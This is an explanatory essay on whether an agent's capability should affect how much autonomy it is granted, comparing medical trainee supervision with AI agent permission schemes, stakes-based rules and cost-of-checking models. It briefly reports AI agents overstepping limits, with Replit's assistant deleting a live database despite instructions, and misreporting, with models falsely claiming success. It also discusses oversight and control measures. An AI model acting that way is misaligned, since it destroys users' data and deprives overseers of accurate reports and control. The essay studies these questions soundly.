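# Should an agent's capability count when deciding how much autonomy it gets?

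## What it means to decide how much autonomy an agent gets

Delegation means giving part of one's work to someone else. Hospitals delegate to junior doctors, law firms delegate to trainee lawyers, and many businesses now delegate to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files as well as answer questions. Anyone who delegates has to decide which actions the agent (the person or machine receiving the work) may take alone and which ones somebody must check first. Almost everyone agrees that this should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, but people disagree about whether it should also depend on how capable the agent is.

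Suppose a patient in intensive care needs a central line, a thin tube that a doctor threads into a large vein in the neck, chest or groin to deliver drugs. Two trainees each ask to insert it without a senior doctor in the room. One has inserted five of these lines and the other sixty. The needle can puncture an artery or collapse a lung. *The Effects of Introducing a Mobile App–Based Procedural Logbook on Trainee Compliance* reports such mechanical injuries in 1.4% of lines in the neck and 2.1% of lines under the collarbone, and notes that complications are more common when less experienced doctors insert the line. Should the two trainees get the same answer?

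Hospitals differ in how much experience they require before a trainee may insert a central line unsupervised. Parikh, Al Bassam and colleagues (2026), in *Current practice, training and skill assessment of central venous access device insertion*, surveyed 199 intensive-care trainees, nearly all of them in Australia. About half had put in four or five lines before they were accredited to do it unsupervised. The procedure room of the University Hospital of Padua is stricter, according to *Safety in training for ultrasound guided internal jugular vein CVC placement* (De Cassai, Geraldini and colleagues, 2021). A consultant directly supervises every line a resident inserts, even when the hospital already counts the resident as proficient, usually after fifty or more insertions. In two matched groups of 1,060 lines each, another operator had to give hands-on help in 2.7% of the proficient residents'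 procedures and 2.8% of the other residents'. These figures do not show how either group would have done alone, because a consultant was watching throughout and could correct mistakes verbally.

### The terms

*Autonomy* here means the range of actions an agent may take without anyone checking them first. A medical trainee has autonomy over central lines if she may insert one without calling anyone first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with very little autonomy because the user has to approve each action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The same software can therefore have more autonomy with one user than with another.

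Some researchers instead use "autonomy" to mean an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Under this definition, a more capable agent is more or less by definition more autonomous, so nobody decides how much autonomy it gets.

*Supervision* is any check by another party that can stop or correct an action. The Padua consultant supervises by standing there, mostly silent, and stepping in if the resident errs or asks for help. A person supervises an AI agent by approving its actions beforehand, or by watching it work and interrupting. Someone who reads the log a month later, after the money is gone, is not supervising in this sense. An agent can be both autonomous and supervised, since it can act without a prior check while somebody watches. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer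 actions individually than new users do but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

*Capability* is what an agent can do at its best, including things nobody asked it to do, while *competence* is how reliably it does a given task properly under ordinary conditions. A trainee who once got a central line into a very difficult patient has shown capability, but her competence depends on whether she places lines properly night after night. Competence in one technique may not carry over to another. Maizel, Guyomarc’h and colleagues (2014), in *Residents learning ultrasound-guided catheterization are not sufficiently skilled to use landmarks*, followed residents who had learned to place central lines with ultrasound. Complications occurred in 10% of their ultrasound procedures and 22% of those in which they had to find the vein from the surface anatomy.

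The same gap appears in AI systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running on 15 different models attempt the same tasks five times each. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt, so one success is good evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of competence. They also mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. The assistant had a capability nobody had asked for, like a trainee lawyer who drafts leases and also happens to have the passwords to the clients' money.

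People easily confuse *calibration* with *discrimination*. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. A junior doctor who says she is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, and gets about eighty right, is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to be less confident when wrong than when right. This doctor has none, because she gave all hundred diagnoses the same confidence, so a supervisor reading her notes cannot tell which ones to recheck.

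Suppose an AI agent decides on refunds and gets eighty out of a hundred right. It reports 99% confidence in every correct decision and 95% in every wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is very poor. A supervisor who had noticed the pattern could check everything below 97% and catch every error. A supervisor who trusted the stated confidence would expect only one error among the twenty decisions marked 95%, when all twenty are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success has the higher confidence, which ignores the absolute numbers.

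*Stakes* are how bad a wrong action would be, which depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it and how soon someone would notice. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a doctor deciding how closely to watch a medical student interview a 29-year-old woman with a cough, then changes the patient to a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The student is the same, but a missed detail could now do much more harm. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) contrast an AI agent that saves its changes to a code repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

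*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A sent email can't be retrieved even if a manager approved it. Most actions that AI agents currently take seem to be reversible. Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions by agents that run on its systems, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But such averages offer limited reassurance because failures vary so widely in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic.

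### Autonomy by task and by degree

A hospital grants a trainee autonomy one task at a time. It may let her put in central lines alone, perhaps only in the neck, while still supervising her other work. *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* (ten Cate and Schumacher, 2022) explains why the task is the right unit for this decision. A skill belongs to a person, while an activity is work that exists whoever does it, and a supervisor hands over the activity. For example, speaking Arabic is a skill, but interpreting for an Arabic-speaking patient is an activity that someone has to assign, and that person may care about discretion and integrity as well as fluency.

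Permission also comes in degrees. Some of the forms described in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* have supervisors rate medical trainees on a scale from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there". For AI agents, the scale that other researchers have taken up most readily comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they vary only the user's role and keep the same model, tools (web browsing, running code, writing documents), computer, and request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

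| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, and summarises a report when the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for direction as it goes. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
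| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs something, such as a password or a yes to its proposed format for the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch. |

The names describe the human's role, so at level 3 the person gives advice and the software does the job. Feng and colleagues also define autonomy a little more broadly than the absence of a prior check. They measure how far the developer has designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement, and a user can be involved by doing half the work.

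One product can operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and found that a product's ordinary chat may run at level 1 while its "deep research" mode runs somewhere between levels 3 and 5. Some browser agents stop for approval only at risky steps, such as logging in or paying.

### Ability and permission

Feng and colleagues conclude from their example that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, working through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. Users may also have reasons other than distrust to limit a capable agent's autonomy. Someone learning a language,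 for example, may want to do most of the translating themselves.

Medicine has the same gap between what people can do and what they may do. Ten Cate and Schumacher write that unlicensed students always work under supervision, "no matter how impressive their performance", and ten Cate and Jarrett (2023), in *Would I Trust or Will I Trust?*, raise the same problem for pharmacy students who have fully mastered a task. *An Innovative Undergraduate Medical Curriculum Using Entrustable Professional Activities* observes that even a supervisor who trusts a student may do the job personally because of the patient's particular illness. Trainees can also get permission before there is any evidence of their ability. Ten Cate and Schumacher write that in some programmes, supervisors assume that a trainee who has reached a certain year is ready for more responsibility, and nobody makes a deliberate decision.

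Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil have turned the distinction into a company procedure. They rate each AI agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. The capability rating sets a ceiling on the permission rating. Risk, reversibility and the company's willingness to answer for the results then determine how far below the ceiling the permission is set. Both working systems they describe run one step below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could pursue that goal from start to finish, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who have some 20,000 field reports to review each year. It could carry out tasks itself but is limited to giving advice, partly because nobody can take back wrongly sized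 equipment once it is down the well.

That ceiling seems hard to reconcile with the calculator agent. An agent with so little capability would presumably land on the bottom step of the ExxonMobil scale, where software acts only when a person calls on it, although Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The disagreement matters because "permission is separate from ability" can mean either that ability does not settle how much autonomy an agent gets or that ability should have no bearing on it. All of these examples support the first reading but leave the second open.

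Users may not give an agent more autonomy as soon as it becomes more capable. If they did, the time it works between stops should jump with each new model. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code instead lengthened smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that users grant models less autonomy than they can handle. The measure is rough, since a faster model finishes sooner and users may have been setting harder tasks.

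### The three views

Autonomy here is something one party grants another and can take back. It differs from personal autonomy, the right of adults to run their own lives. A man who spends his savings foolishly is exercising that right and needs no one's approval. A medical trainee who may not yet operate alone has not lost that right, because it never included putting a patient at risk. Nor does the word imply that software has a will of its own. Staufer and colleagues say explicitly that they mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

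There are three main positions on how to decide how much autonomy to grant. The stakes-only view is that autonomy should depend only on the consequences of a wrong action, whoever the agent is, so the two trainees in intensive care get the same answer. The competence view is that evidence of competence and calibration should count as well, so the answer can be yes for the trainee who has placed sixty lines and no for the one who has placed five. The third view is that greater capability can be a reason for tighter limits, which seems more plausible for an agent that can do many things nobody asked it to do than for a doctor placing a line.

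The stakes-only view concerns consequences, but it is independent of consequentialism, the ethical theory that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes. A consequentialist deciding about the trainees would normally want to know how likely each one is to make a mistake, because that changes the expected loss, but the stakes-only view excludes that information. Someone who rejects consequentialism could still hold the stakes-only view, for instance because they believe every patient facing the same danger is owed the same protection.

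## The case that only the stakes should matter

Amazon's Q Developer, an AI agent for people who run software on Amazon's servers, diagnoses and fixes faults on its own. Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for online shopkeepers, never changes a shop without approval. TinyFish, a software company that publishes advice on deploying agents, says that the underlying technology is the same and that both choices are correct, because a mistake would have different consequences in each case.

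TinyFish recommends sorting tasks by whether a mistake can be undone, how much it would affect (the "blast radius") and how quickly someone would notice it. An agent may draft a document alone, since nothing happens until somebody uses the draft, but a person should approve a price change that every customer will see. Under this advice, an organisation doesn't relax its supervision of a task as the agent proves itself, because deleting a table of data remains more dangerous than reading one, however good the agent becomes.

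Most people who hold this view in its pure form write deployment guidance. Think Build Ship's *Blast Radius* calls for a limit on how much harm an error can do, "no matter how capable the model gets". Talentica's *How Much Autonomy Should Your AI Agent Have* comes close. It uses a grid of reversibility against impact and sets in advance how much checking each square requires. Both are short pieces of advice from practitioners, and neither compares permanent levels of autonomy with levels that change as the agent improves.

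Weaker forms of this view are more common among researchers. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, but their distinction leaves room for competence to influence the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) focuses on which actions a system may take, what could follow from them and how good the safeguards are, but it also considers what the system can do. The technical blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a customer-service agent that approves refunds under $50 on its own, needs confirmation above $200 and always passes disputes to a person. The dollar thresholds reflect the stakes, but they were also based on failure rates measured while people were supervising the agent, so its competence helped to set them.

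A rule meant to consider only the stakes can also end up counting competence. TinyFish reports that the payments company Klarna lets its AI assistant handle two-thirds of customer conversations and passes the rest to people. It says the remaining third are ambiguous and could damage a relationship that is hard to repair, though they are no harder technically. The possible damage is about stakes, but ambiguity is mainly a reason to expect more mistakes from the assistant.

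The main objection to permanent levels is that they treat the best and the worst agent alike. Suppose one agent gets one large refund in ten wrong and another gets one in ten thousand. If a person must approve every refund above $200, both agents take the same staff time and keep customers waiting equally long, although the second agent's reviewer will almost never find a mistake. If refunds below $50 need no approval, the worse agent can keep making small mistakes unchecked. Any such rule also assumes an error rate without stating it.

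Defenders have a good partial answer, which is to make the action safer instead of trusting the agent. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes before sending them, or save a copy of a database before each edit. Mistakes then do less harm, so the rule permits more autonomy for capable and incapable agents alike. This works well for much of what software does, but a doctor about to put a needle near an artery has no such option.

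### How one published rule works

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a much more detailed rule, for AI systems that write software, defend it and test it by attacking it. It assigns a maximum level of autonomy to each kind of action using five properties:

- *Consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
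- *Time-criticality* is high when the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- *Verifiability* is high when something independent of the acting model can check the result, preferably an ordinary test program or a mathematical proof.
- *Adversarial exposure* is high when an attacker could shape the information the agent acts on, or when the action touches the AI's own training data, weights or checks.

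Some decisions stay with people whatever their ratings. These include changing what the software is supposed to do, changing the limits on the agent, switching off a safeguard, and retraining or replacing a model. For everything else, the organisation rates the action and looks up the highest level of autonomy allowed for that rating. Level 0, at which a person does the work, is always available.

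| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the agent acts, and people hear afterwards or not at all | Undoing is fast and automatic, consequence is low, an independent check exists and adversarial exposure is low | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| 3: the agent acts within preset limits while a person can veto or halt it | Undoing or an independent check is available and there is no time for review, or the action misses only one condition for level 4 | Blocking a source of internet traffic, with the block expiring by itself |
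| 2: a person approves each action | Consequence is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for review | Adding AI-written code that controls logins |
| 1: the agent advises and a person decides | No good independent check exists, and consequence or adversarial exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system that an attacker may have influenced |

Suppose an agent flags a server as infected and could cut it off from the network. A false alarm could interrupt service to customers, but waiting for a decision could give an attacker time to copy data. Ghanem allows level 3 if the company has a tested way of restoring the server automatically and level 2 if it doesn't, regardless of how well the agent has spotted infected servers in the past.

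An agent can therefore have very different autonomy levels within one job. It may run attack programs against an isolated copy of a system at level 3 but need approval for each live target. Ghanem also points to the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. Missing nine flaws does little harm in an isolated test, though it would be alarming if nobody else were going to look for them. A stakes rule can therefore give a mediocre agent a great deal of freedom in such a test.

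Read literally, the table would allow level 3 for a severe and irreversible action if an independent check exists and there is no time for review. Ghanem rules this out elsewhere in the text by requiring that actions within the preset limits be reversible and that the machine be unable to take any other action that cannot wait for review. Anyone adopting the rule should add that restriction to the table.

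This also isn't a pure stakes rule, because verifiability depends partly on who is acting. If the checker is an AI model, Ghanem asks whether it tends to miss the same flaws that the acting model tends to introduce. The measure is the rate at which the checker misses the acting model's own flaws, divided by the rate at which it misses independently planted flaws. A ratio of one means that the two models fail independently.

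A rule that counts the independence of the check but ignores the agent's competence can give more autonomy to the agent with more undetected flaws. Suppose a checker misses 10% of planted flaws and 30% of the flaws in model A's code, a ratio of three. For model B it misses 10% of both, a ratio of one, so B may qualify for a higher level of autonomy than A. But if 1% of A's programs contain a flaw and 5% of B's do, then in every thousand programs from each model, the checker misses three of A's flawed programs (1% × 30%) and five of B's (5% × 10%).

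### Why a good record might not count

The argument for ignoring competence is strongest where mistakes are rare but severe. A few hundred actions without a mistake cannot rule out an error that happens once in a thousand actions, and the errors people most want to prevent may be rarer than that. An organisation that relaxes its supervision after a good year could be mistaking luck for competence.

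Rare errors also add up. If each action independently has probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, a standard formula that Shu and Wei (2026) give in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. Even an agent that causes a disaster, on average, once in 100,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one over that many actions, and software can get through them quickly. Shu and Wei conclude that AI systems should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or selling off large financial holdings.

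However, the formula doesn't support ignoring competence. With an agent ten times as reliable, the chance of disaster over the same 100,000 actions falls from 63% to about 10%. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on the disaster, but the difference should matter to anyone choosing between the two agents. Shu and Wei also offer a theorem that humans keep overall control if AI systems cannot take irreversible decisions, directly control critical resources or expand their own powers without approval. The proof adds little, because its conclusion that humans stay in control follows largely from the requirement that they authorise everything important.

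It takes an enormous number of successes to show that an agent almost never fails, but thirty wrong refunds in the first hundred are enough to show that it fails often. So the argument from rare errors is a reason to distrust good records in dangerous work, but not to ignore bad ones, as a strict stakes-only rule would.

Another argument is that an agent's capability can change while the stakes of a task stay the same. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that an agent can be accurate one day and make things up the next because somebody altered its instructions or updated the model. A doctor's skill rarely changes overnight, but evidence about an AI agent can go out of date without anyone noticing. For example, TinyFish's article cites a 14% success rate for Devin, a programming agent, that is already badly out of date, while the article's advice about deleting tables still holds.

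AWS draws a different conclusion from the same worry. Its design keeps a running record of trust in each agent and holds back new versions until they pass an evaluation. If the problem is that evidence goes stale, one option is to keep updating it rather than do without it.

Stakes can also change over time. Think Build Ship describes a hypothetical executive assistant that starts by reading a calendar and then gets access to email, files, customer records and finally money. Each step seems reasonable, but by the last one a mistake could do far more damage than anyone considered at the start. TinyFish cites Shopify's experience that systems become harder to reason about as the number of tools grows from 20 to more than 50. The organisation usually makes these changes itself, so it is more likely to notice them than a subtle change in a model. Stakes are therefore a steadier basis for a rule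 than capability, though somebody still has to reassess them.

### Fixed rules and outside limits

A fixed rule is easy to audit. To check compliance, an inspector needs only a list of actions, their classes and the approvals, and doesn't have to judge the agent. It is also harder to argue for an exception when the rule admits no evidence about the agent. Without such a rule, a confident trainee can cite last month's successes, and a manager who wants the work done faster has an incentive to agree. Shu and Wei expect this pressure to grow with AI, because competition rewards organisations that cut the time and labour spent on review.

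People then argue instead about how to classify the action. They may disagree about whether an email is reversible if the sender can apologise, or whether a $240 refund needs approval if the agent pays it as five refunds of $48. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to a named person in each organisation, and accepts that this makes organisations hard to compare.

Even a rule with an exact number needs interpretation. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) requires that every autonomous act be reversible in less than five minutes. An auditor could time the reversal, but a mistake can do harm for weeks before anyone notices it, and restoring a file doesn't help if strangers have already read it. This is why TinyFish asks about detection as well as reversal.

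Rules are harder to evade when something other than the agent enforces them. Instructions alone did not stop Replit's AI assistant from deleting a live database. Ghanem notes that the company recovered the data from a backup, then separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures work whether or not the agent follows instructions.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a system built on this principle in a working business application. The language model can only propose actions from a published list, each with required information and permissions. The application checks every proposal and carries it out itself, asking a person to confirm sensitive ones. They ran 25 scenarios with the full system and again with some of its safety layers switched off. The full system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe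 actions and stopped the other two safely. With those layers off, the AI completed 17. The restrictions seem to have made it more useful, because specific error messages helped the model correct itself, while generic ones led it to retry blindly or falsely report success.

Sohail and Haider describe some of their protections as "architectural invariants, not statistical estimates". If the code never offers the model an action that the user lacks permission for, nobody needs to estimate the model's error rate. But the guarantee covers only violations the code can detect. With the layers off, the application's ordinary permission checks caught most violations but missed two edits to the wrong record, because the user had permission to edit that record and the request was in the correct form. Catching such a mistake required asking the user which record they meant. Twenty-five scenarios in one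 application also provide little evidence about rarer failures.

Outside limits therefore support the stakes-only view most strongly for actions that nobody ever wants the agent to take. They support it less for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, such as editing a record or paying a refund. Someone still has to decide whether to check those actions, and the agent's error rate is relevant to that decision.

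### Acting now or learning first

Another drawback of irreversible actions is that they remove the chance to learn more first. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), about whether to develop land now or wait. They showed that if better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

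Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old records. Deleting them now would save $10,000 in storage over the next year and $20,000 after that. There is a 20% chance of a lawsuit in which the company would need the records, and not having them would then cost it $100,000. The company will know in a year whether there is a lawsuit.

| Choice | If there is a lawsuit (20%) | If there is none (80%) | Expected value |
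|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | −$70,000 | +$30,000 | +$10,000 |
| Never delete | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | +$20,000 | +$16,000 |

Someone who compares deleting now with never deleting would delete now and expect to gain $10,000. Waiting is even better, because the company gives up the first year's saving but deletes the records only after learning that it doesn't need them. A calculation of expected loss that leaves out the option of waiting can therefore approve an irreversible action too early.

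This is a strong reason to treat irreversible actions as a separate class, but it doesn't show that competence is irrelevant. The result depends on the 20% chance of a lawsuit, because waiting beats deleting now only if that chance is above 12.5%. An agent that could reliably pick out archives with a 5% chance would do better to delete those at once, which has an expected value of $25,000, against $19,000 for waiting. The agent's skill at judging archives therefore affects what it should do and how far the company should trust its judgement.

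The argument also supports delay more than it supports supervision. A manager who approves the deletion this afternoon, knowing nothing the agent didn't, still destroys the option. Checking helps when the reviewer has new information or is willing to wait for it.

### Rules that already ignore skill

Several long-established rules restrict people and machines regardless of how capable they are. One of the oldest is the principle of *least privilege* in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed in 1975 that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still taught it to university students from the original page four decades later. The principle mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer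 programs could have been responsible.

Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access their work requires, so even a brilliant programmer can't get into the payroll unless her job calls for it. But this limits access by need and not directly by what is at stake, so someone whose job is dangerous gets dangerous privileges. Employers usually consider competence when they decide who gets that job, so skill still influences who ends up with those privileges.

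A rule in European data-protection law comes closer to the stakes-only view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as set out in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Refusing someone a loan could qualify, but recommending a film normally would not. The article does not mention accuracy, so it covers a system that is right 99.9% of the time as well as one that is right 60% of the time.

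Exceptions apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights protect people from more than error, since someone who loses their livelihood may reasonably want a hearing even if the decision was correct.

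A court applied the rule requiring a human check to the cases of four Uber drivers, whose accounts the company had deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in three of the four cases, the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A rule that requires a human check therefore also needs some standard for that check.

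Article 22 is still an imperfect example of a stakes-only rule. It covers only machines, so a human clerk can make the same decision without a second person reviewing it, whereas a true stakes-only rule would treat the clerk and the machine alike. Performance can also matter under the contract exception. Turki explains that whether automation is necessary currently depends partly on whether an equally effective human alternative is available, and deciding that can mean comparing how well each does the job.

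The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would change that test so that having a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. The change may not survive, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package in October, and Parliament was still discussing it in November. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, though the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

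Two-person checks come closest to the view that only the stakes should matter, because they apply to experts too. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system require two separate keys where feasible, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. They also mention the rule that a nuclear weapon fires only if two different people give the correct command. With two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can cause the harm. Skill makes accidents less likely but doesn't prevent dishonesty, so a better record is a poor reason to give one person both keys.

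Many hospitals use the same idea for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose, such as chemotherapy. A second nurse independently calculates the dose before the first one gives it, even if the first has twenty years' experience. The second nurse should do this before seeing her colleague's answer, since otherwise she may simply agree with it. Ghanem says that people who approve an AI agent's actions should likewise form a judgement before they see its recommendation.

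But hospitals require training for both of the nurses who prepare chemotherapy, and militaries choose carefully who holds the keys to a nuclear weapon. In both cases, competence determines who may take part, but because the stakes are high, even the most competent person may not act alone.

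## The case that competence and calibration should count

Checking an agent's work takes time, and it prevents more mistakes when the agent makes more of them. Most of the case for the competence view follows from this. When two agents do the same task and their mistakes would have the same consequences, checking may be worthwhile only for the agent that makes more mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

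Four quantities decide the matter:

- The error rate, *e*, is the probability that a given action by the agent is wrong.
- The loss, *L*, is the cost of a wrong action that nobody corrects. This is where the stakes come in.
- The catch rate, *d*, is the probability that supervision detects and corrects a wrong action.
- The cost of checking, *c*, is the time, money and delay spent on supervising one action.

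If the agent acts alone, a fraction *e* of its actions go wrong and each of those costs *L*, so the average cost per action is *eL*. If somebody supervises, the organisation pays *c* every time, whether or not there is a mistake to find. The supervisor also misses a fraction 1 − *d* of the mistakes, which adds *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Autonomy is therefore at least as cheap as supervision when

*eL* ≤ *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

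Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *c* + *eL* − *edL*. The *eL* on each side cancels, leaving

*edL* ≤ *c*

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents, and the right-hand side is what the check costs. Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the threshold error rate, *e*\*, which is the highest error rate at which letting the agent act alone costs no more than supervising it:

*e*\* = *c* / (*dL*)

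Suppose a check costs $5, the supervisor catches 80% of mistakes and an uncorrected mistake costs $500. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%. For an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, each $5 check prevents an average of $2 in losses. For one that is wrong 4% of the time, it prevents $16. Only the first agent should act alone, even though the stakes are identical.

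| Cost of 1,000 actions | Agent wrong 0.5% of the time | Agent wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $2,500 (5 uncorrected errors) | $20,000 (40 uncorrected errors) |
| A person checks everything | $5,500 (1 uncorrected error) | $9,000 (8 uncorrected errors) |

A stakes-only rule has to treat both agents the same way. Checking both costs $14,500 and checking neither costs $22,500, while checking only the second costs $11,500. The central argument for the competence view is that, whatever the figures, a rule that treats two agents alike wastes money on one of them whenever one is above the threshold and the other is below it.

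Checking both agents leaves nine uncorrected errors, compared with thirteen if only the worse one is checked. But the $5,000 spent on checking the better agent could instead pay for a second check of everything the worse one does. If that second check also caught 80% of the errors that reached it, about seven uncorrected errors would remain across both agents. Errors that get past one reviewer are probably harder to spot, but the second check only has to catch more than half of them to leave fewer than nine. So competence matters even to someone who cares only about preventing errors, as long as there is a limit on how much checking anyone can do.

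Under the rule, a supervisor who catches fewer mistakes raises the threshold, but bad supervision is only a reason to spend less on that supervision, not a reason to trust the agent. An agent that makes a lot of mistakes that nobody can catch shouldn't be doing the task at all, and the formula leaves out that option. It also doesn't account for supervisors who overrule good actions, and it treats the error rate as known when the organisation has to estimate it.

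The same calculation can include automatic tests. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that a narrow coding agent whose work has to pass tests may be easier to verify than a stronger general model acting in someone's account. Suppose the agent with the 4% error rate writes code, and a test that costs almost nothing catches nine in ten of its errors. Only 0.4% of its programs then reach a human reviewer with an undetected error. That is below the 1.25% threshold, so the human check now costs more than it saves.

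Under this rule an organisation reviews either all of an agent's actions or none of them. This may no longer hold if unreviewed mistakes feed into later actions that are also unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this spread and finds that reviewing only some actions can then have the lowest cost. In its illustration, an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review should take 78% of its actions unreviewed, and one whose expected harm is 80% of that cost should take only 8% unreviewed. It labels these agents "low-stakes" and "medium-stakes", but expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error. A careless agent can have the same expected harm as a careful agent whose mistakes do more damage, so the labels don't show how much competence contributes.

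### Where the rule came from

This reasoning is older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. For example, a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes can act on its best guess or reject the envelope and leave it to a person. Chow's rule is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

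*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. This is the threshold *c* / (*dL*) when a person catches every mistake, so that *d* is 1. The exact probability doesn't matter above 80%, because the machine should answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

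Chow's rule applies to each case separately, so the same machine can read a clear postcode on its own and hand off a smudged one. An organisation that follows the rule doesn't have to set one level of trust for everything the machine does.

Weighing errors against checks can be difficult. A hospital may not want to say how many hours of a consultant's time are worth one collapsed lung. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two ways around this. One sets the highest acceptable average loss among the cases the machine decides, and lets it decide as many as it can within that limit. The other fixes the share of cases it must decide and minimises the average loss among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's model, handing over the cases with the highest expected loss.

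The second version describes a busy hospital quite well. Suppose two trainees need to insert central lines at the same time, in very similar patients, and only one consultant is free to supervise. She should watch the trainee who has placed five lines rather than the one who has placed sixty. A rule based only on the stakes gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* extended this reasoning to software that can also ask a question. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut learned from about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked, or went ahead.

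Horvitz scores each possible outcome from zero to one and picks the option with the highest expected score. Suppose that opening the calendar or leaving it closed scores 1 if that is what the user wants and 0 if it isn't. Asking scores 0.8 either way, because it is a small interruption. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it has an expected score of *p* and leaving it closed has an expected score of 1 − *p*. LookOut should therefore leave the calendar closed when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar when it is above 80%.

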